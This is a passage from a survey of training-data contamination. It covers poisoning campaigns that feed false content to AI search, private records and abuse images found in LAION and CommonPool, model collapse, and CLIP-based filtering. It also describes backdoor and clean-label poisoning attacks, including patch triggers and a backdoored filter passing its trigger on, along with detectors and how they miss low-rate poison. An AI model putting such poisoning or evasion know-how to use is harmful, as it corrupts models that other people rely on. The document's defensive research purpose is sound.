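The Reddit group r/poisonai has managed to get a false claim into an AI search summary, though probably not through training. In June 2026 its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. For a time, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo about it got an AI summary stating that the president was dead, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group had about 46,000 followers by August. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action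 because the group is "clearly satire".

The system almost certainly drew the summary from pages it looked up when someone asked. The posts gave 7 June as the date of death, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) described the false answer on 25 June. The models it lists behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools include Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the year before. A model cannot have learned in training about posts written after its release. AdNews also found that the answer seemed to have been corrected by August, and a search result is much easier to correct than a trained model.

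Others have confused search with training in the same way. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who put a false article on his website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for training and suggests live search, despite the title of Schneier's post. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers a Cornell University study of manipulation through search, in which text posted by users changes the answers of systems that fetch web pages on request.

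*Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, a user's post on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, summarizes a video by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel and website that tests computer hardware. According to the post, Gamers Nexus began hiding false data in its performance charts, so that chatbots asked for a frame rate answered with a cookie recipe. The targets are language models that copy the channel's results. Such direct wrong answers also suggest that the chatbots were reading the charts when asked, so the case is not evidence that a trained image model changed.

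Another YouTuber used subtitle files to mislead AI tools that access her videos, according to a headline on the page of PC Gamer's *Wannabe supervillain pulls AI heist to steal competitor traffic*. This attack also uses text, but it could affect speech recognisers trained on subtitles. A developer could catch much of it by checking the subtitles against the audio.

| Campaign or tool | Main target | Reported effect | Where the effect occurred |
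|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Language and code models | None measured | – |
| r/poisonai | Language models | False answer about Trump's death | Search |
| Gamers Nexus charts | Language models that read charts | Recipes in place of test results | Probably live reading |
| Fawkes, LowKey | Face recognisers | Misidentification in tests | Training or stored photos |
| Glaze, Nightshade | Image generators | Spoiled pictures in tests | Training |

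### Harm to deployed models and to other people

There is no known measured case of creators' altered uploads making a deployed image, face or video recogniser worse. The Fawkes team's tests on Microsoft's and Amazon's services come closest, but the researchers supplied the altered photos themselves and tested only whether the services recognised the people pictured. If Microsoft did train against Fawkes, it took the tool seriously, but its service had not necessarily suffered. Nightshade targets image generators, and Shan and colleagues found it had little effect on models like CLIP.

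Evidence may be lacking because altered pictures are rare. Companies also don't publish such failures, so small or local damage could have gone unnoticed.

The same uncertainty applies to collateral damage, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* called "a huge risk" in August 2026. An altered photo on Flickr affects a university group in the same way as a company, and the group probably has less money for cleaning its data. The group might be training a program that describes pictures to blind people. No measurements show that such damage has happened, and a few altered photos in a large collection should have little effect on general accuracy.

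False text is a more immediate problem for accessibility than altered pixels. A creator who fills alt text or subtitles with nonsense to mislead a crawler may also mislead the blind and deaf people who rely on them. Glaze and Nightshade avoid this because they change only the picture, not its description.

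## Private, illegal and AI-generated material in the crawl

Uncontrolled input is material that enters a training set without anyone choosing it, whether or not its label is right. Most of the material in a crawl is uncontrolled, unlike pictures that an artist has deliberately altered with Nightshade. A scan of a passport, a photo of a crime or an AI-generated video gets in because it was on a page that the crawler visited.

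A photo can be unacceptable as training data even when its label is correct. LAION-5B contained photos of children from Brazil and Australia, many labeled with their names, ages and locations, according to *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026). These labels match the photos well, so LAION's CLIP filter, which removes images that don't match their text, would not be expected to drop them. But the accurate labels are harmful because they connect a child's face with a name and a place.

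### Personal documents and faces in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, a 2025 audit of DataComp's CommonPool, is the most detailed measurement of private material in a web dataset. In April 2025, the researchers tried to download the images from 12.8 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion links, chosen at random. About a fifth of the sampled links no longer worked.

The rest was too much to look through, so the researchers used programs to narrow it down. One program read any text inside the images. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched that text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers, so they inspected flagged items by eye and counted only what they could confirm.

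Images found in CommonPool included credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Some of the documents were copies of images posted elsewhere. A social media account had posted a military document that included a social security number, apparently the account holder's own, but CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the image from the dataset.

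The researchers counted résumés more systematically:

1. A search for words such as "curriculum vitae" in the text inside images found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded.
2. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that did not obviously belong to an invented person.
3. For 168 of them, the researchers found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page that matched the document in at least three details.

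The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés correspond to about 168,000 in the whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The audit's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval, and it is conservative because it excludes people without a findable profile. The 805 legible documents would scale to about 800,000. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

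CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring their faces. A detector, SCRFD, marked the faces in each image, and the standard download program blurs the marked areas unless the user turns this off. To see what SCRFD missed, the researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face where SCRFD had marked none. The researchers checked these by eye and found 854 real human faces, 357 drawings and 234 false alarms. Scaling the count of real faces up to the whole dataset gives an estimated 100 to 119 million images with an unblurred face.

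SCRFD had found faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it missed only a small share of them. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, about the size of a small icon. Across 12.8 billion images, however, even a small share includes many people. The estimate covers the full list, and someone downloading it today would receive fewer images because of the dead links. But the estimate also leaves out any face that both detectors missed.

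Blurring also leaves other identifying information in place. About 102,000 images in the sample carried a location tag of the kind cameras add to photo files. The researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. The download program extracts such tags by default and stores them with the image.

The researchers audited the dataset's contents but did not train a model on it to see what the model would reveal. They cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen produced near-copies of some training pictures when given the original captions. The risk is therefore clearest for image generators. A classifier that only outputs one of 1,000 categories can't reproduce a passport, although a face recogniser trained on named photos can identify the people in them.

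### Abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examines whether LAION-5B included child sexual abuse images. David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared cryptographic and perceptual hashes of the dataset's images with child protection organisations' lists of known abuse images. To find images that were not on any list, he used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to known ones. The researchers did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

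404 Media reported in December 2023 that the search had found 3,226 suspected cases, and that outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION immediately withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M. It had filtered both datasets for illegal material before releasing them.

LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the dataset. Its partners, including the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, supplied about 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, so it could find illegal ones without opening them. It had computed its own hashes in 2023 to detect swapped images, after Carlini and colleagues warned about split-view poisoning. LAION removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset, and estimates that more than half of them were already dead.

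LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound. That is reasonable for working links to the exact files on its partners' lists, but the total number of abuse images could be higher. Hash matching can't count them all, because an exact hash misses a known image that a website has resized, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. Thiel's search found many unlisted images that outside parties later verified.

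The successor, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 in two versions. For the first, LAION also removed about 65 million pairs in which the image scored very high on its detector for unsafe images and the text contained suspicious words. For the second, stricter version, it removed about 176 million pairs to get rid of most pornography. It also deleted all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as leading to private information about children, although it could confirm only some of them. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse images out of web-scale data, and recommended that other groups obtain hash lists too.

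Two later cases show that the problem was not limited to LAION. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images used to train programs that detect nudity. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the centre found nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors. That is about one in a thousand, compared with one in 2.6 million for the links that LAION removed. NudeNet's images came partly from pornography sites, which probably explains much of the difference. The dataset had been available for download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

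Amazon found far more suspected material in data it had gathered for its own models. It filed hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 and removed the files before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated images, although many people had taken them as evidence of large numbers of such images. All were matches with hashes of known images of real victims. Amazon deliberately matched loosely and says that a high percentage were false positives, so the number of real abuse images is unknown. Hash lists also can't identify new images. Classifiers such as the one OpenAI (2026) described in November are meant to do that.

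### Models that outlast their dataset

Cleaning a list of links doesn't change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's work but asked companies to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway then removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from a public download site.

The abuse images' influence on such models is unknown. A generator can combine what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary photos of children, so its ability to produce abuse images doesn't prove that it learned from real ones. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the images, which no outside researcher could lawfully do.

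The withdrawal also made these models harder to audit. A photographer checking whether Stable Diffusion trained on her picture, or a security researcher checking whether someone poisoned it through an expired domain, would need the original list of image addresses and the files they returned at the time. LAION no longer distributes the list, and anyone who downloads the images from an old copy risks possessing illegal material. Copies still circulate. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee yjernite asked one uploader to update or remove what seemed to be the original version.

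Re-LAION-5B is only a partial substitute for checking whether a photographer's picture was in LAION-5B. Any picture in the new dataset was also in the old one, but a missing picture may have been among the tens of millions of pairs that LAION removed, nearly all of which were legal. LAION suggests that people with old copies compare them with the new list and delete whatever is missing from it. The many harmless deletions hide which few links led to abuse images, but people who follow the advice lose part of the record of what earlier models were trained on.

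Companies can lose track of their data even when none of it has been withdrawn. Amazon told Bloomberg, whose report The Star carried, that it had no details about the origin of its data that would help investigators. The US organisation that receives such reports said it couldn't act on them because it couldn't trace the images or get them taken down.

### How much of the web is AI-generated

A company that collects photos of the world also collects AI-generated images and videos of things that never existed, usually without knowing which ones are generated. This makes them uncontrolled input, even though most are legal and their labels may be accurate.

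Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues estimate in *Measured from the feed* (2026) that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos with AI in 2026, while McGrady estimated in 2024 that YouTube had 14 billion public videos. The researchers recorded 3.3 million videos on the public feed of OpenAI's Sora over 54 days and monitored a counter on the website of HeyGen, another video service. These two services accounted for about 133 million videos a year. The rest of the estimate relies on figures that other companies published, and Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion. Many of these videos never leave the user's account, so the total doesn't show how many a crawler would find.

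Counts of AI-generated content on the platforms themselves are more relevant to training, though the samples are small. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. On TikTok, about a quarter of the results for hashtags such as #health and #history contained AI-generated imagery. The Instagram results included only 13 such posts. More than 80% of the AI content on the two platforms was photorealistic. Only about half of the AI content on TikTok and 23% on Instagram had an AI label from the platform or the uploader, so a collector who relied on these labels would miss much of it.

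Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts it was shown. The Decoder reports that 104 of them (21%) were AI-generated. None of the first 16 were, and the share then rose steadily. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google knows whether this reflects what people upload or what the recommendation system promotes.

These figures come from search results and recommendations, which favour popular material, so they don't measure the share of all videos on a platform. Stanusch and colleagues also found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted over 80% of what they counted on TikTok. However, dataset builders often collect material in a similar way. The Kinetics team searched video titles, and Facebook selected Instagram photos by hashtag. A video dataset built from TikTok's top results for #history in 2025 would have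 included many invented historical scenes.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a recent image crawl. The large public datasets are too old to use for this. LAION-5B draws on web snapshots up to September 2022 and CommonPool on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, so nearly all their pictures date from before image generators were in wide use.

### Model collapse

The best-known worry about generated data is model collapse, the gradual loss of variety when each generator trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, mainly with language models. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits of different colours by the ninth generation.

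The basic mechanism is easy to see with a collection of 1,000 photos of crows, two of which show white crows:

1. A first generator trains on the collection. Suppose it learns the proportions perfectly, so each crow that it draws has a 0.2% chance of being white.
2. It draws 1,000 new crows. On average two will be white, but the chance that none will be is $(1-0.002)^{1000}$, or about 13.5%.
3. A second generator trains only on these 1,000 pictures. If none of them shows a white crow, it has no way of knowing that white crows exist, and neither will any later generator.
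4. If the first generator happened to draw one white crow, the second gives white crows a 0.1% chance, and they are more likely to vanish in the next round.

| Generations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that white crows have vanished | 13.5% | 28% | 39% | 54% | 71% |

White crows can also become more common by luck, but they can't come back once they are gone. In a collection with 100 such rarities, about 54 would be missing after five generations, while black crows would look much the same as before. An average quality score would hardly change.

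The same thing happens to features that vary continuously, such as size. If each generator estimates the average and the variance of the crows' sizes from $n$ pictures and draws the next set from a bell curve with those values, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2 .$$

With 100 pictures per generation, the variance halves in about 69 generations, and with 1,000 pictures in about 690. Chance alone therefore acts slowly in large collections, except on things so rare that only a few examples exist. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. More pictures don't necessarily reduce these errors, which can build up from one generation to the next.

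The main reply is that nobody has to throw the real photos away. If the 1,000 original photos stay in the collection and each generator's pictures join them, the two white crows never disappear. Their expected share also stays at 0.2%. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. For a simple linear model, they compared the two policies mathematically. If each round's data replaces the old data, the error after $t$ rounds is $t$ times the error of the first model. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

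$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times that of the first model, however many rounds follow, because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing collection. Experiments with generators of text, images and molecules gave the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues' own results point in this direction too, since keeping 10% of the original data left only minor damage.

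The reply is convincing for a company that has stored its old crawls, because such a company is unlikely to replace all of its real data as in the crow example. But the reply depends on the real files still being available, and a newcomer who relies on published links can't count on that because so many of the links have died. A dataset of links from before 2022 is valuable partly because its pictures are real, and it shrinks every year as more links die. Accumulation keeps rare things from vanishing, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay common enough to learn. If generators draw too few white crows and their pictures make up most of the new material, the share of white crows still falls.

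### Recognition systems trained on generated pictures

Model collapse is a problem for generative models and doesn't apply directly to recognition systems. A classifier produces labels, not pictures, so its output does not normally return to its own training set. The exception is when developers use one model's outputs as labels for the next, such as when they train small speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts.

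Generated pictures can still harm a classifier, much as ordinary web data can. They may show too little variety, such as crows that are always black and in profile. They may also be consistently wrong for their label, as when a generator asked for a "crane" draws only birds and the pictures are labeled as the building machine. If most pictures with one label are generated, the classifier may learn to recognize traces of the generator instead of the object.

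In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2023) tested the overall effect of generated pictures in training data. They used Stable Diffusion to make counterparts to the photos in ImageNet and MS-COCO, mixed them with the real photos in different proportions, and trained models on the mixtures. Generated pictures made the models worse at their tasks, by an amount that depended on the task and on the share of generated pictures. This is direct evidence that contamination can reduce model quality even when every picture has an intended label. It is weaker evidence about today's web, because the generator dates from 2022 and because the generated pictures people choose to post are usually better than a generator's average output.

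Later results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how the pictures are made. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Imagen on ImageNet so that its pictures matched the dataset's categories. A classifier trained only on the generated pictures then recognised 64.96% of real test photos, or 69.24% when the generated pictures had a higher resolution. The same kind of network usually reaches about 76% when trained on real photos. But adding the generated pictures to the full set of real photos made classifiers more accurate than training on the real photos alone.

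Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared larger amounts in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* and found that generated pictures were only slightly less useful than real ones for training CLIP, but much less useful for training ordinary classifiers. They helped classifiers most when real photos were scarce, for example with fewer than half a million ImageNet pictures, and when the test pictures differed a lot from the training set. Zolkepli's synthetic recordings of "thanks for watching" similarly helped Whisper by supplying examples that the real data lacked. In all of these cases the developers chose what to generate, knew the intended label and controlled how much they added, whereas someone who finds the same pictures in a crawl doesn't know what they were meant to show or how many of them there are.

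## Filtering, detection and controlled collection

Companies can filter the data they have crawled, or they can be more careful about what they collect. Quality filtering aims to make the model more accurate, attack detection aims to find examples that someone planted, and controlled collection aims to ensure that a company knows where each picture came from and may use it. A measure that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly. A sharp, accurately captioned photo of a dog would pass a quality filter even if an attacker had planted a small checkered square in the corner, which attack detection should flag. A passport scan with an accurate caption would pass both checks, even though the company should not have collected it.

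### Filtering by similarity

The usual quality filter for image-text data is the one LAION used, which keeps a pair if CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption are similar enough. The vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only four, and that a photo of a dog on a beach had the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). These are the scores for three possible captions:

| Caption | Vector | Score | Kept at 0.28? |
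|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | (0.7, 0.5, –0.5, –0.1) | 0.30 | Yes |
| "my best friend, summer 2019" | (0.9, –0.3, –0.3, 0.1) | 0.20 | No |
| "IMG_2041" | (0.7, 0.1, –0.7, 0.1) | 0.10 | No |

All the vectors have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. For the first caption that is 0.35 + 0.25 – 0.25 – 0.05. The second caption is true but would teach a model little about dogs.

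*DataComp* (2023) is the best-known test of such filters. It held the training program and the amount of computing fixed, so that only the choice of pairs differed. These are the results for its largest pool:

| Pairs used for training | Number | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's filter for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
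| Best 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Best 30% that also resemble ImageNet photos | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Removing pairs at random never helped, so the benefit came from which pairs the filters dropped. The last filter was designed to select pictures that resemble ImageNet's, which probably explains why it raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points and average accuracy by only 4.2.

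Filtering helped less when the model and the pool were larger. With a smaller model and a tenth of the pool, keeping the best 30% raised ImageNet accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.1 in the table. Part of the difference may be that the larger model, at 72% accuracy, had less room to improve than the smaller one, at 46%. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. Models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered pool than on filtered versions of it, though a model with only 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do so. If the same is true of images, quality filtering mainly saves computing time, and a company with enough computing time could eventually stop filtering for quality.

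### What the filter throws away

ImageNet's photos come disproportionately from the United States, so a filter that looks good on ImageNet may be discarding pictures from elsewhere. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest datasets reported before. They removed only harmful images and personal information.

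They first trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion of these pairs, using the same amount of computing each time. Going from 10 to 100 billion lowered the largest model's ImageNet error only from 25.6% to 24.9%, and the differences across the usual Western-centred tests were not statistically significant. Performance on rarer material improved much more. On Dollar Street, a set of household photos from around the world, a medium-sized model correctly guessed where a photo came from 41.7% of the time after training on 100 billion pairs, compared with 35.9% after ten passes through 10 billion.

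One study tested filtering by comparing 5 billion English image-caption pairs that CLIP selected from the full collection with 5 billion random English pairs. It also tested a second filter, trained on the researchers' own web data. The CLIP filter did best on Western-centred tests, but both filters did worse than random selection on the other tests, particularly those of cultural diversity. The random pairs were in English too, so the loss of other languages can't explain why the CLIP selection did worse. CLIP must also have selected certain kinds of pictures and captions more often than others.

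Keeping only English pairs does further damage. English made up about 35% of the collection, while Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers, made up 0.036%. Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven rare languages to 1% each by repeating their examples. The model became clearly better at matching pictures with captions in those languages and slightly worse in the common ones. Rebalancing therefore looks like a remedy with little downside, although it can only repeat examples already in the crawl.

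*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines what a CLIP filter removes from CommonPool. The filter dropped material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and was more likely to keep material relating to Western countries. Some of the groups it dropped most were already rare in the unfiltered data, and filtering made them rarer. The rates for particular groups are rough because the researchers had to infer who was in a picture from captions and automatic detectors.

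The CLIP filter also did not remove the need to control what is collected. Hong and colleagues found large numbers of images from pornography sites that had passed both CommonPool's filter for explicit content and the CLIP filter. The CLIP filter also kept pictures from stock-photo and news sites at much higher rates than average, as one would expect given that professional sites write accurate captions. These pictures are often under copyright.

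### Whether a filter inherits the faults of its training data

CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that contain their own captions as printed text, so filtering with CLIP carries this bias into the next dataset. CLIP probably learned its cultural skew from the web too.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) measured how sensitive a filter is to the quality of its own training data. They began with 10 million fairly clean image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M and replaced increasing shares of them with unfiltered web pairs. They trained a CLIP model on each mixture, used it to filter 128 million other pairs, and trained a new model on the pairs it kept. The filtering models' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually as the share of unfiltered pairs grew, but their usefulness as filters dropped with even a small share, and from then on their selections were only slightly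 better than no filtering.

A good classifier is therefore not necessarily a good filter. One model was as useful for filtering as OpenAI's CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower. Fang and colleagues trained their best filter on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. A model trained on the data this filter selected from CommonPool reached 81.4% on ImageNet, about two points higher than the best result in the table above. People can thus improve a dataset far too large to check by hand if they check the filter's training data, though few organisations could afford to have 357 million captions verified.

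These experiments concern ordinary web noise. A filter with a backdoor would be a worse problem. If someone had trained CLIP to associate a checkered square with basketball, it would presumably give high scores to the image-text pairs that would train the next model to make the same association.

### Similarity scores as a test for attacks

A low similarity score reveals some simple attacks. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP's score as a baseline detector against 19 attacks. At a setting that also removed about 5% of the clean examples, this baseline found 97.4% of the poisoned pairs in a simple patch backdoor and all of those in a targeted attack whose captions did not fit the pictures. But its average across all 19 attacks was 36.5%, and it found none of the poisoned pairs in two attacks meant for models that answer questions about images.

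The two successes suggest a simple precaution for link datasets, which is to score the files again after downloading them. This would probably catch many placeholders, advertisements and crude attacks, but it would miss a trigger added to a picture that fits the old caption.

### Looking for outliers

Huang and colleagues, who found the birthday cakes in CC3M, built their detector specifically to find planted examples. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, then check where it places each picture in its embedding space. A backdoored model places pictures with the trigger close together and far from everything else, because it has learned to treat the trigger as their most important feature.

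The detector takes a random batch of about 2,000 pictures and measures how far each one is from its 16th-nearest neighbour. It then divides this distance by the same distance for each of the 16 neighbours and averages the results:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of picture $q$ and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th of them. An ordinary picture in a crowded region scores about 1. If a picture's 16th neighbour is 0.8 away while its neighbours each have theirs within 0.4, it scores 2 and looks suspicious.

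The method works because poisoned pictures are rare. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, there is an 81% chance that a poisoned picture is the only one in its batch of 2,048, so all its neighbours are clean and far away. If 10% is poisoned, the batch contains about 200 others like it, close enough together to look like ordinary data. Huang and colleagues largely restored performance at the 10% level by comparing each picture with its 256th-nearest neighbour instead.

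They report the detector's performance as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned picture higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The table gives this probability for two kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The last two columns show how often the attack worked on ResNet-50 before and after they removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new model. They chose which data to remove using a close variant of the formula above.

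| Attack | Detection, ResNet-50 | Detection, ViT-B/16 | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkered patch | 99.9% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, captions left correct | 97.1% | 71.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Colour filter | 99.6% | 97.7% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 99.9% | 96.6% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.9% | 88.4% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Faint wave pattern | 99.7% | 97.3% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
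| Three triggers, one wrong answer | 99.7% | 96.6% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several wrong answers | 98.7% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One chosen photo, no trigger | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |

The detector performed worst against clean-label attacks on ViT-B/16, where three versions of it scored between 69% and 71%. With scores that low, an owner would have to discard a large part of the dataset to remove most of the poison. But the attack itself worked only 19% of the time on that network, so the model had barely learned the trigger and the detector had little to find. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for detection and then training any network on the cleaned data.

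The model with the patch backdoor scored 17.0% on ImageNet before the detector removed 10% of the training data and 16.2% after, and the average over seven datasets hardly changed. But nearly all of the removed data was harmless. The researchers had obtained 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, so the detector removed about 230,000, while an attack on 0.01% of the data involves only about 230. Removing 1% was enough against the simple patch.

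Huang and colleagues report that their detector can process CC3M in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. That time excludes training the model the detector needs, which took roughly 100 processor-hours. The owner must then train a second model on the cleaned data. For a collection of billions of pictures, the additional training run would be the main expense. The models in the study were also small and weak by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

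### Training methods that resist poison

Other methods leave the poisoned examples in the dataset and try to stop the model from learning from them. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions and often matches a picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own, which breaks the link between a planted picture and its planted caption. SafeCLIP sorts picture-caption pairs into safe and risky groups and trains the model to match pictures with captions using only the safe pairs. CleanCLIP repairs a finished model by training its image and text networks separately on clean data.

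Huang and colleagues tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. RoCLIP reduced the success of the patch backdoor from 100% to 0.1%, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 17.0% to 12.8%. SafeCLIP stopped the patch completely without losing accuracy. With either defence, the faint overlaid picture still worked more than half the time, and neither had any effect on the targeted attack on one photo. Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so their comparison may not show these two at their best. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), however, says that SafeCLIP does harm the model, because it trains on only part of the pairs. In November 2025, Yao and colleagues reported attacks through caption text that defences of this kind did not stop.

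### Newer detectors and what they miss

In September 2026 Li and colleagues proposed a detector that doesn't require training a model on the suspect data. It looks for what poisoned examples must share to push the model in the same direction. It uses public CLIP networks to check, for example, whether a phrase recurs unusually often and whether pictures that look alike also have similar captions. It then removes the examples that stand out on several such measures.

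On average it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. A method labelled Detect-CLIP in the comparison, apparently Huang and colleagues' detector, found only 7.4% of the poisoned examples, and 4.8% for the patch backdoor. The two groups' results are hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that some of these attacks poisoned a larger share of the data, so the poisoned examples had each other as neighbours.

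The new detector seems to have the opposite weakness. In a test that varied the amount of poison for one attack, it missed the poisoned examples at all four tested rates below 5%. The LAION-400M attack needed a rate of only 0.00025%, so the detector's high average over 19 attacks is little evidence that it would work on a web crawl. It also removed 5–10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean mixture from several sources. So if it flags a tenth of a dataset, the owner can't conclude that there has been an attack.

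Removing most of the poisoned examples doesn't always stop an attack. In one case, a detector removed 91% of them, and the retrained model still gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time. Experiments on language models suggest that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the training data. If that is true of this attack, the remaining 9% may have been enough.

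Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, asked how much it helps to have a few examples that an expert has already checked. Their verified set for CIFAR-10 contained 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on other pictures compares every training image with these 22 and gives the most similar ones the most weight. The estimated probability of poison is

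$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate, and $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. If the two poisons have weights of 3 each and the twenty clean images have a combined weight of 4, the estimate is 6/10. The method removes everything at 0.5 or above.

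Against three kinds of targeted attack, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average while removing no more than 2% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. The method worked less well against backdoors, whose success rate fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only half of the poisoned images, but this still lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

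The method takes little effort once somebody has found two poisoned images, but finding those two is hard. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the pictures that attackers had altered without changing the label. The method therefore suits a company that already knows it has been attacked and wants to find the remaining poisoned images, but the company needs another way to discover the attack. Nobody has tested the method on a web-scale collection.

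### Better detection scores and worse models

Choosing a cleaning method by its detection score can also lead to the wrong choice. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that changes only labels. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a model classify 99.7% of trucks with a trigger as deer, although no training image contained the trigger. Dey and Islam cleaned the data with different methods and, unlike many earlier researchers, judged each method by training a new model on the remaining data.

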